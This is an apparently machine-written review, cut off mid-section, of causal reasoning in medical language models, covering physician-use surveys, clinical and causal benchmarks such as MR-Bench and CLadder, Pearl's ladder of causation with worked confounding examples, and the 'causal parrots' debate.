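# Causal reasoning in medical language models, and whether clinicians can understand and rightly trust their outputs

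## How language models came into clinical decisions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Since about 2023, physicians have used these programs to look up research, draft notes and, less often, get suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. How safely a clinician can act on those suggestions depends partly on whether the model infers what a treatment would do to a patient or repeats patterns from the text it was trained on. It also depends on whether the model's explanation lets the clinician tell good advice from bad.

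### What the programs are

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. It picks up grammar and a great deal of factual knowledge in the process. Developers then tune the model by showing it sample questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by having it produce answers and rewarding the better ones (reinforcement learning). Pretraining treats statements about causes like any other sentences. Medical text contains many such statements, so a model can reproduce many of them correctly whether or not it can work out a new one.

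A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before or with its answer. Users first obtained traces by asking for them in the prompt. Developers later trained models to write long traces before answering, and *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 series as the example. A trace helps because the model predicts each new step from text that includes the earlier ones, which breaks a long problem into shorter ones, though individual steps can still be wrong.

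A model's knowledge from pretraining stops at the date of its training text, and the model can produce fluent but false statements. Retrieval addresses both weaknesses. Software first searches a collection of documents, such as guidelines, journal articles or a drug database, and gives the results to the model, which answers from them and can cite them. Some systems search every time, while Google's Med-Gemini searches only when the model's estimated confidence is low.

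A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is built for general use. A medically tuned model, such as Google's Med-PaLM or MedGemma, has had further training on medical material. A clinical product is software that a vendor builds around either kind of model, often adding retrieval, calculators or a link to the hospital's electronic records. Test results for a model alone therefore do not directly apply to a product that contains it. Medical tuning also does not guarantee a better model. Ren and colleagues tested 19 small open models on eight sets of mostly exam-style questions. Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the highest average score (0.660), while the best medically tuned model averaged 0.613.

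### How many physicians use them, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. According to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 who answered the question on use named at least one way in which they use AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The most common uses were these:

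| Use in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The AMA's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) gives a higher figure, 81%, for the share of physicians who use AI in their practices. That figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers, so 72% is the better estimate. Even 72% covers more than language models, since "assistive diagnosis" can include software that reads scans. The answers are self-reported and do not show how often physicians use the tools. In 2026 the AMA also lengthened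 its list of uses from 15 to 17 and began counting partly completed questionnaires, so the growth since 2024 is somewhat uncertain.

Only about one physician in six reports using AI for diagnosis. But the use that grew most, summarizing research and standards of care, also informs clinical decisions when a physician reads a summary of the standard treatment for a condition and then prescribes that treatment.

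### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

Much of the early confidence in these models came from their scores on licensing exams. According to the medical newsletter Peter Attia MD, leading models now routinely score above 90%, while medical students average about 59%. But most of the clinical work is done before a model sees an exam question. The question's writer has picked out the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and made sure that one option is right. A physician with a new patient has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which possibilities to keep open. The question sets also have faults. Ren and colleagues found that many items in MedQA, a standard set in the style of the US licensing exam, refer to an image that the set does not include.

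A model's performance can depend on the question format, even within a single exam. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares models with physicians on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on the matching questions. But on questions based on a patient's history, gestational age and test findings, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician.

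Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 general models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a clinical reference work. As each case unfolded, the model had to pick out the differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the findings so far), then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan the management. A fifth category covered miscellaneous reasoning questions. The researchers ran every case three times per model, and medical students scored the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer key.

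Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, but it varied by stage in much the same way across models. In the researchers' regression, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis than on the choice of tests. Relative to the same baseline, it was 8 points higher on miscellaneous questions, 5 points higher on management and 8 points lower on the differential diagnosis. Peter Attia MD puts accuracy at roughly 75% on the differential and 85% to 95% on the final diagnosis and management.

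The figure in the headlines was worse, with models often failing more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. These questions ask for every correct option, and a single omission or wrong inclusion counts as a failure. A model with 75% accuracy on individual options can therefore fail more than 80% of the questions. For example, suppose a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with a probability of 0.75⁶, or about 0.18, and so fails about 82% of the time.

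Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas a good clinician keeps several possibilities open. The low scores are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it, because a list of possibilities fails under the scoring rule whether it is too long or too short.

The researchers also combined the five categories into one index. They plotted a model's five accuracies as the corners of a pentagon and divided its area by that of a perfect pentagon. Scores ran from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than for plain accuracy, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy hides important differences. Much of the extra width is arithmetic. The index equals the average product of neighbouring accuracies,

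(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5,

so a model with the same accuracy *a* in every category scores *a*². Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, close to the range that the researchers report. The index and plain accuracy also rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98). The scores by stage are the more informative result.

The study's design limits how widely its result applies. Rao and colleagues switched off web search, retrieval and optional reasoning settings, so they measured the models' baseline performance rather than their best. Models optimised for reasoning still scored higher on the index, averaging 0.76 against 0.67. The study did not compare the models with physicians, and its analyses date from 2025. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, the general practitioner Susana Manso García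 adds that the cases are public and may have been in the models' training text, which would raise their scores.

A study published in *Science* the same month found more favorable results. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its differential included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them, according to the medical reference service epocrates. On real emergency department records, the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). These results are compatible with those of Rao and colleagues, who counted a list as successful only if it matched the key exactly. The *Science* study required only that the correct diagnosis appear somewhere on the list. That measure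 is more relevant to a physician who wants to be reminded of a missed possibility, while an exact match is more relevant to one who would treat the list as complete.

Ren and colleagues studied the gap between exams and practice by testing models on treatment choices. Their benchmark, MR-Bench, draws on 1,000 hospital admissions, 250 from each of four periods, in MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised intensive-care records. Each question gives the model the patient's diagnoses, history, allergies and the medicines taken before admission. In one task the model must fill in a drug the researchers removed from the prescription list, and in the other it must select the procedures the patient underwent. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be right. For the drug task, the researchers preferred wrong options that interact dangerously with the right one.

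GPT-5 had the highest average accuracy, at 0.641, with 0.738 on procedures and 0.544 on drugs. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, scored 0.781 on the MedQA exam questions and 0.436 on MR-Bench, though part of that drop comes from MR-Bench's harder answer format. Medical tuning raised some models' exam scores but lowered their scores on hospital records. MedGemma 4B, for example, beat the general model Google built it from by 17% on the exam-style sets but fell 27% below it on the hospital records. By contrast, all nine tuned models built on Meta's Llama improved on MR-Bench, by 23% to 52%. A gain on exams alone therefore does not show whether tuning will help or hurt on hospital records.

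MR-Bench uses the treating physicians' decisions as its answer key, which limits what it can show about causal reasoning. A model can score well by predicting the drug that patients with the same diagnoses usually receive, without estimating what that drug would do for the particular patient.

### Correct, causal and faithful

High scores on any of these tests show that a model's answers are often correct, but they don't show whether its reasoning is causal or its explanation faithful. Reasoning is causal if the answer depends on what an action would change, and not merely on what tends to occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation puts these two kinds of question on different levels. An explanation is faithful if it names what in fact drove the answer. Sim and Chen draw a related distinction between a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, and reasoning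 behaviour, which is the logic that leads to it. They find that most work on medical models examines only the outcome. Faithfulness needs separate attention because a reasoning trace is itself output, so a model can write a sound argument that had no part in producing its answer.

Sim and Chen mention that young children who receive paracetamol wheeze more often. The drug may cause the wheeze, or viral infections may cause both the wheeze and the fever for which parents give the drug. The second possibility is confounding, in which a common cause makes an association differ from the causal effect. Suppose infections account for the entire link, and a physician asks a model whether the parents of a feverish toddler should withhold paracetamol to prevent wheezing. The model answers no and explains that infection causes both the fever and the wheezing. The answer is correct, and the explanation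 describes the causal structure accurately.

Suppose the child's record also contains a specialist's remark that paracetamol is fine, and deleting only that remark changes the model's answer to yes. The model's correct answer was then based on the specialist's opinion, not on the role of infection, so its explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Another model might advise the parents to withhold the drug because children who take it wheeze more often. If the model did base its answer on that association, its explanation is faithful, although the advice is wrong and the reasoning is not causal. The faithful explanation is more useful to the physician because it reveals the mistake.

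*Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small comparison of four chatbots on ten exam-style cases, reports several wrong diagnoses that came with persuasive justifications.

Researchers separately measure physicians' trust, which is their attitude towards a system, and their reliance, which is what they do with its advice. A physician who doubts a model may still accept its suggestion at the end of a long shift. In the AMA's survey, 88% of respondents rated validation of safety and efficacy as important for adopting AI tools. They were describing what would win their trust. To learn how often physicians follow wrong advice, researchers have to run experiments in which they know beforehand which advice is wrong.

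## What a causal question asks, and what answering it requires

A physician choosing a treatment needs to know how it would affect the patient. Hospital records instead show how earlier patients fared under the treatments their doctors chose for them. Estimating that effect from the records requires assumptions about what causes what, and some questions require stronger assumptions than others.

### The ladder of causation

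Pearl's ladder has three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what tends to occur together. For example, anyone with enough records can answer the question "Do patients who received this drug die more often than patients who did not?" by counting. In symbols, the answer is P(y | t), the probability of outcome y among patients who received treatment t.

The middle level, intervention, concerns the result of an action: "If we gave this drug to everyone admitted with this infection, how many would die?" The answer is P(y | do(t)), where the do-operator, do(t), means that someone sets the treatment to t regardless of what the doctor would otherwise have chosen based on the patient's condition.

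A counterfactual question, at the top level, is about what would have happened to a particular patient if something had been different. For example, if a patient received a drug and survived, would she have died without it? Nobody can observe the answer, because she can't both receive the drug and go without it.

Purely observational data (records of what happened without anyone assigning the treatments) cannot settle causal questions without added causal assumptions, however much of it is collected. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains that the causal hierarchy theorem establishes this.

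### Graphs, equations and the do-operator

Researchers write such assumptions down as a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a simple graph for a drug given in hospital, one arrow runs from severity to treatment, because doctors take severity into account, and two more run from severity and treatment to death. Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption. For example, drawing no arrow from the patient's age to treatment assumes that age had no influence on the doctors' choice except through severity.

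A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term U, which stands for every influence that the model leaves out:

- severity: Z = f(U_Z)
- treatment: T = g(Z, U_T)
- outcome: Y = h(T, Z, U_Y)

The do-operator in do(T = 1) replaces the equation for treatment with T = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from severity to treatment. A randomised trial removes the same arrow in reality because chance decides who gets the drug, so a trial can measure a causal effect even if nobody knows how doctors normally choose whom to treat.

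### When the treated die more often and the treatment works

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same infection:

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300 | 90 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| All | 400 | 95 (23.75%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |

Treated patients died more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among both severe and mild cases. The totals are misleading because doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients. Three quarters of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with one sixth of the untreated. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome.

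The adjustment formula corrects for it:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z)

One takes the death rate at each level of severity z and weights it by the share of all patients at that level. Here 40% of the patients are severe and 60% mild, so the calculation is:

- everyone treated: 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.15
- nobody treated: 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.22

The treatment lowers mortality from 22% to 15%, preventing one death for about every 14 patients treated. The crude comparison uses the same four death rates but weights them by P(z | t), the mix of patients doctors chose to treat or not treat.

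The formula gives the causal effect only under certain conditions. The variables in z must block every back-door path, which is a route in the graph that starts with an arrow into the treatment and creates an association between treatment and outcome. If doctors also withheld the drug from frail patients, and frailty raises the risk of death, adjusting for severity alone is not enough. z must not include anything that the treatment changes. Each level of z must include both treated and untreated patients, since otherwise one of the death rates is missing. The treatment in the records must be the one the physician is considering, and treating one patient must not alter another's outcome.

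We can check only one of these conditions from the table, that each level of severity includes both treated and untreated patients. The rest depend on how the hospital works. For example, staff might have recorded severity two days after treatment began, and the drug might make some mild cases severe. The drug would then do some of its harm by increasing severity, and adjusting for severity would leave that harm out of the estimate. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the crude figures would be the right ones, so the drug would raise mortality from 15% to 23.75% and the same thousand records would support the opposite advice.

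### Whether the treatment saved this patient

In the first version, where severity comes before treatment, one severe patient was treated and survived. If nothing else influences both treatment and survival among severe patients, 70% of these patients would survive with treatment and 60% without it.

In a structural causal model, one answers a counterfactual question in three steps. One infers the patient's noise term from what happened to her, changes the treatment, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise term. For a severe patient, only four kinds of noise term matter, because there are only four ways to respond to the drug. The death rates fix some sums of these groups but not their sizes. Two of the possible divisions of 100 severe patients are:

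| How the patient would respond | Fewest saved | Most saved |
|---|---|---|
| Survives only if treated (saved) | 10 | 40 |
| Survives only if untreated (killed) | 0 | 30 |
| Survives either way | 60 | 30 |
| Dies either way | 30 | 0 |

In both columns, 70 patients survive with treatment and 60 without it. The treatment must save at least 10 patients to raise survival from 60 to 70. It can save at most 40, because only 40 would have died without it. If S₁ is the survival rate with treatment and S₀ the rate without it,

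max(0, S₁ − S₀) ≤ share saved ≤ min(S₁, 1 − S₀).

This patient is one of the 70 who survive with treatment, so the chance that the treatment saved her is between 10/70 and 40/70 (14.3% to 57.1%).

A perfect trial with a million patients would not narrow this range. It would measure the 70% and the 60% more precisely, but we would still see only one of each patient's two possible outcomes, and both columns would still fit the results. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive bounds of this kind and show that they are sharp, meaning that the same data cannot give a narrower range without further assumptions. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, extend the result to treatments and outcomes with more than two values, such as several doses.

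If we assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it, only the first column remains possible, and the probability that the treatment saved this patient is 14.3%. That assumption is false for a drug with rare but fatal side effects. The true probability is then higher, because a drug that kills some patients and still raises survival by 10 points must save more than 10 in every 100.

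Knowing more about the patients can also narrow the range without additional assumptions. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) divides patients by their other characteristics, computes the bounds in each group and combines them. Suppose a blood test splits the 100 severe patients into two equal halves. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 90% in one half and lowers it from 80% to 50% in the other, so the overall rates are still 60% and 70%. The treatment saves between 25 and 30 patients in the first half and between 0 and 10 in the second. For a treated survivor whose test result is unknown, the probability that the treatment saved them now lies between 35.7% and 57.1%, a narrower range than before. Because survival falls in the second half, the treatment must kill some patients, so anyone who had assumed otherwise and answered 14.3% was wrong.

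### A good prediction that would be a harmful guide

Confounding by indication can make an accurate model dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. One program learned readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

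Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the care there worked well. Caruana (2017), in the slides for *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept these patients alive. The records contain P(death | asthma) for patients who mostly received intensive care, whereas the admission decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)), the probability that an asthmatic patient would die if sent home. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* makes the general point that doctors cannot choose a treatment from even near-perfect predictions alone, because they also need an estimate of the treatment's effect.

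Whether the model is good therefore depends on its use. According to Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), a model with the asthma pattern suits a health insurer, who wants to predict how patients will fare under existing care, but it must be corrected before anyone bases treatment on it.

The most accurate programs in the 1990s project were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The project's researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew how to remove the asthma pattern, but they could not read the networks to find similar patterns. The later study by Caruana and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Their readable model, fitted to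 the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, as well as to those with asthma. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

Their repair was to delete the asthma term or have an expert redraw it. Either way, the correction comes from medical knowledge, because the data could not supply it. None of the 46 patient features in the study records the care that a patient received, so the adjustment formula has no treatment variable. Because doctors usually admitted asthmatic patients, the records could also provide little evidence of how such patients fare at home.

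### Diagnosis as a counterfactual question

Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that diagnosis is a counterfactual question, not only one of association (which disease is most probable given the symptoms). They describe an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, so a program that ranks diseases by probability may put it near the top. But emphysema is unlikely to be causing these symptoms, and is associated with them mainly because they share causes. A good doctor would suggest something like angina.

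Richens and colleagues therefore rank each disease by how many of the patient's symptoms would be expected to disappear if that disease alone were cured, a measure they call expected disablement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smoker has emphysema with a probability of 0.6 and angina with a probability of 0.5. Curing emphysema, if she has it, would remove 0.2 of her three symptoms on average, while curing angina, if she has it, would remove two. Emphysema scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and angina 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so angina ranks first even though emphysema is more likely. A second measure, expected sufficiency, counts the symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were removed. The two measures gave almost identical results.

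The researchers compared these rankings with a ranking by probability alone. Both methods used the same disease model, a network of causal links from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms. Each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50 of the 1,671 written test cases, listing as many diseases as they wished. For each case, the algorithms returned a list of the same length as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true disease.

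The doctors' average accuracy was 71.40%, compared with 72.52% for the associative ranking and 77.26% for the counterfactual ranking. The associative ranking beat 21 of the 44 doctors and the counterfactual ranking beat 32. For the single most likely disease, the counterfactual ranking was only 2.5% more accurate than the associative one. On lists of more than five diseases, it reduced misdiagnoses by about 30%. It also helped more with rare diseases, placing the true disease higher than the associative ranking did in about 30% of rare and very rare cases, compared with 24.7% of all cases.

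Both algorithms used the same model, so the difference in their results must come from what each one looked for. This is good evidence that, given a sound causal model, looking for the disease that best explains the symptoms works better than looking for the most probable one. Doctors and epidemiologists supplied the model, so the result is not evidence that a program can learn one from data. The model also assumes that diseases never prevent symptoms. This plays the same role as the assumption that a treatment never kills, helping the algorithm compute a single number where data alone would give a range.

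The written cases may also have favored the counterfactual method. Each case started from a disease and described a typical patient who had it, so that disease probably caused most of the symptoms. Real patients have symptoms from old conditions and unrelated complaints too. A disease that causes none of the current symptoms can still need treatment, as the smoker's emphysema would.

### Recall, application and derivation

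The programs in these studies worked from patient records or from a model that experts built. A language model is trained on text that already contains many causal statements. It might answer a causal question in three ways, which require different capabilities.

Recall means stating a causal fact that is in the training text, such as that ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, can cause a dry cough. Application means working out what known facts imply for a particular patient. A model that applies this fact would name the drug as a possible cause if a patient began coughing a month after starting it, but would look for another cause if the cough came first. Derivation means working out an effect from data, for example by applying the adjustment formula to the hospital's thousand records. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives a reason to treat derivation separately: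 text mentions many correlations whose causes nobody has explained, and recalling known facts doesn't help with those.

A language model can easily appear to have derived a causal answer that it only recalled. Sim and Chen credit GPT-4 with inferring the direction of causation between variables in the diagnosis of neuropathic pain. But a model that has learned from textbooks which nerves supply which parts of the body could give the right direction without analyzing any patient's data. Zečević and colleagues raise a similar objection to a popular test with 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, in which language models receive only the names and pick which variable causes the other. Tests that separate recall from derivation use invented names or change one fact in a patient's record.

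A model may fail even to recall a fact that appears in its training text. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a model reliably memorises a passage only after 100 or more exact repetitions. Some wording of a well-known side effect may be repeated that often, but an interaction described in a single case report probably is not.

### The causal parrots argument

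Zečević and colleagues argue that language models only recall causal claims from their training text. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to imply that a system trained on passively collected data cannot answer causal questions, yet language models sometimes answer them correctly. Zečević and colleagues propose that this is possible because text can contain the causal assumptions that the theorem requires. A person can learn that altitude affects temperature by analyzing measurements from many mountains, or by reading it in an encyclopedia.

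They illustrate this with a known correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to wealth. In their toy version, half of all countries are rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and a coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and a different coin lands heads. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, the chance of many laureates is 1/2. If someone made every country eat a lot of chocolate, the chance would be 1/4, the same as for countries overall. A learner who sees only the two correlated variables cannot tell that the intervention would give 1/4, but could after reading that wealth drives both and that chocolate does not produce laureates.

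From this, the researchers conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training text, and giving that fact was the best way to predict the text. The model would then be a "causal parrot", reciting correlations between questions and causal statements. It would also repeat false causal statements, since nothing in this process separates them from true ones.

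The researchers tested three models from 2022 or earlier (GPT-3, Luminous and OPT) and later added GPT-4. One set of 20 questions used chains such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 rose to 100%. Luminous and OPT improved too, but in some settings only by answering "yes" to every question, which is enough to score 75%. GPT-4 scored 100% without examples, although the researchers warn that earlier versions of their questions may have been in its training data. The models were unreliable at reconstructing known causal graphs from the names of the variables, and GPT-3's graph changed considerably with the wording of the question.

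These results show that the older models reasoned poorly, but they don't establish the conjecture. Proving it would require tracing the causal facts in the training text and showing that they were the best answers under the training objective. Zečević and colleagues concede that this is nearly infeasible. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because one can suppose that almost any correct answer came from some sentence in the training text.

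One of the paper's own results fits its argument badly. Six of its questions were about causal chains of invented things with names like "Quab" and "Blaong", about which the training text presumably states no causal facts. GPT-3 answered none of them correctly, while GPT-4 answered all six. Six questions is a small sample, but answering them correctly requires applying a general rule about causal chains to new terms. A defender of the argument could reply that GPT-4 learned the rule from text too, which is probably true, but nobody calls it parroting when medical students learn general rules from text and apply them to new patients.

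### What passive training can teach

Pearl used to think that machine learning was limited to the lowest level of the ladder. In Mackenzie's interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), he accepts that this limit no longer holds when the data is text, because text can contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He still maintains that ChatGPT has no causal model. After coaching, it gave him an excellent answer about a prisoner in front of a firing squad, but he expected it to need the same coaching again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure. He based this prediction on informal trials of an early system, and testing it on newer models requires cases that share a structure but differ in content.

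*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes two replies to the parrots argument. The first is that experimental results remain experimental when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment, so a model trained on scientific articles has learned from more than observational data.

This reply is partly right. A report of a randomised trial answers a question about intervention for patients like those in the trial, and a model that recalls the report correctly can repeat the answer. Physicians know most treatment effects the same way. But medical text also contains many confounded findings described in causal language, and a model has to distinguish these from trial results. Trial reports also cannot establish what would have happened to an individual patient if treated differently. For example, the only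 evidence might be that 70% of severely ill patients survive with a treatment and 60% without it. Putting the chance that the treatment saved a given treated survivor at 14.3% then requires the assumption that the treatment never kills, whether or not the model's answer mentions it.

The other reply is that passive training can teach a method for finding causes. Lampinen and colleagues trained a program to imitate an expert working with five linked variables, A to E. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The program never acted during training, and D never affected E in its examples. The researchers then let it experiment on new systems in which D was a main influence on E. It found the link and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy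 than to strategies based on correlation.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game with objects that differ in color, shape and texture. One of these properties determines which object earns a reward, and the player can alter objects to find out which property it is. The prompt contained four worked games in which the deciding property was always one of the same two, and the test games used the third. Chinchilla could solve the test games only if the worked games included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the worked games that gave the best performance.

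These experiments refute the general claim that a system trained passively can learn nothing about causes except the facts it has read. They are less informative about treatment advice. The program succeeded because it could experiment at test time, and in a follow-up, watching without intervening was not enough. A language model that receives a patient's record is also only observing, though it can suggest a test or a trial of treatment for the physician to carry out. But a sick patient allows few experiments, and she cannot both receive the drug and go without it. The systems in the study were also small and had no feedback loops, which many processes in the body have.

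A language model could still derive an effect from hospital records, because it can get from text the causal assumptions that, by the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone cannot supply. Given the thousand records, it could use the fact that doctors tend to give strong drugs to the sickest patients, identify severity as a confounder, and apply the adjustment formula to get 15% and 22%. But it could not have learned from text how this particular hospital kept its records. If staff entered severity two days after treatment began, the correct figures may be 23.75% and 15%, and the model would have to request the time of entry to find this out.

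## Tests of causal knowledge and inference

Researchers have tested whether language models can recall causal facts, apply them to new cases and derive effects from data. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, became one of the most widely used of these tests. It gives the model a causal graph and some probabilities, and the model must work out what follows from them.

### CLadder and what high scores on it mean

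A computer program writes CLadder's questions. It picks a graph, a set of probabilities and a type of question, puts them into words and computes the yes-or-no answer. In one question, talent and effort each affect admission to elite institutions, and the correlation between talent and being hard-working is −0.66 among admitted students. The model must say whether talent affects being hard-working, and the correct answer is no. Admitted students with less talent have usually worked harder, so the two are correlated in this group even though neither affects the other. Admission is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and looking only at people who share it creates a false association. Hospital records can mislead in the same way, because they include only people who came to hospital.

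The original set has 10,112 questions covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025, *CRAwDAD*). Some questions replace one variable with an irrelevant one, or replace every variable with a nonsense word, so that models can't rely on recalled facts. Guessing would score about 50%. In the original results (repeated in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% and GPT-4 scored 62.0%. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the steps of formal causal inference raised its score to 70.4% overall and to 62.05% on counterfactual questions. *CRAwDAD* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open model trained to reason before answering, scored 84.2%, and 89.4% when it debated its answers with a second model.

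The 2026 models do better still. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% on 9,866 newly generated questions, both with a medium amount of reasoning. But the researchers argue that these scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning, because a far simpler program came close, at 87%. That program was a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees. It was trained on surface features such as the length of the question, the first and last probabilities in it, and whether it contains words like "increase" or "not".

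| | CLadder, all types | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

The shortcuts come from the way the program writes its questions. For collider questions like the one about talent, the answer is always no when the question asks whether one thing affects the other, and yes when it asks whether one does *not* affect the other. A model can answer many questions about a treatment's average effect by comparing the first two probabilities, even when the question lists seven. In the hospital with a thousand patients, comparing the two overall death rates gave the wrong answer. If a quick comparison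 nearly always works on a test, the test cannot show whether a model knows when to adjust.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background information and the graph lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly until the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", and then it was almost always wrong. CLadder has been public since 2023, and the researchers think models probably learned its patterns from copies in their training text. Four open models that had probably not been trained on it scored 52% to 64%, but all four scored above 94% after training on 16,000 CLadder examples.

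Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can often guess a deleted graph from the names of the variables, so a small drop in performance without the graph doesn't prove that the model ignored it when it was there. On deterministic counterfactuals, in which fixed rules determine every outcome, the random forest did no better than chance, while both GPT models scored above 93% with reasoning. The surface features that the researchers identified therefore cannot explain the GPT models' answers to these questions. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, which would be surprising if the model were only matching memorised patterns.

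CounterBench, an independently written set of counterfactual questions, provides the strongest evidence against the models' causal reasoning. Every commercial model scored at about chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%, so whatever the models do to answer CLadder questions did not work on these. But GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the prompt asked for a one-word answer, so the set-up may have caused part of the failure.

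*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each CLadder question provides everything needed for the inference. The test therefore also leaves out a decision that physicians face first, which is whether the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion.

### Laboratory tests and an answer that sounds right

For *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (2025), Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests, 33 at each level of the ladder. They tested OpenAI's o1 and a small Llama 3.2 model from Meta on these questions. Four medically trained raters judged whether each answer was accurate and scored its reasoning from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor).

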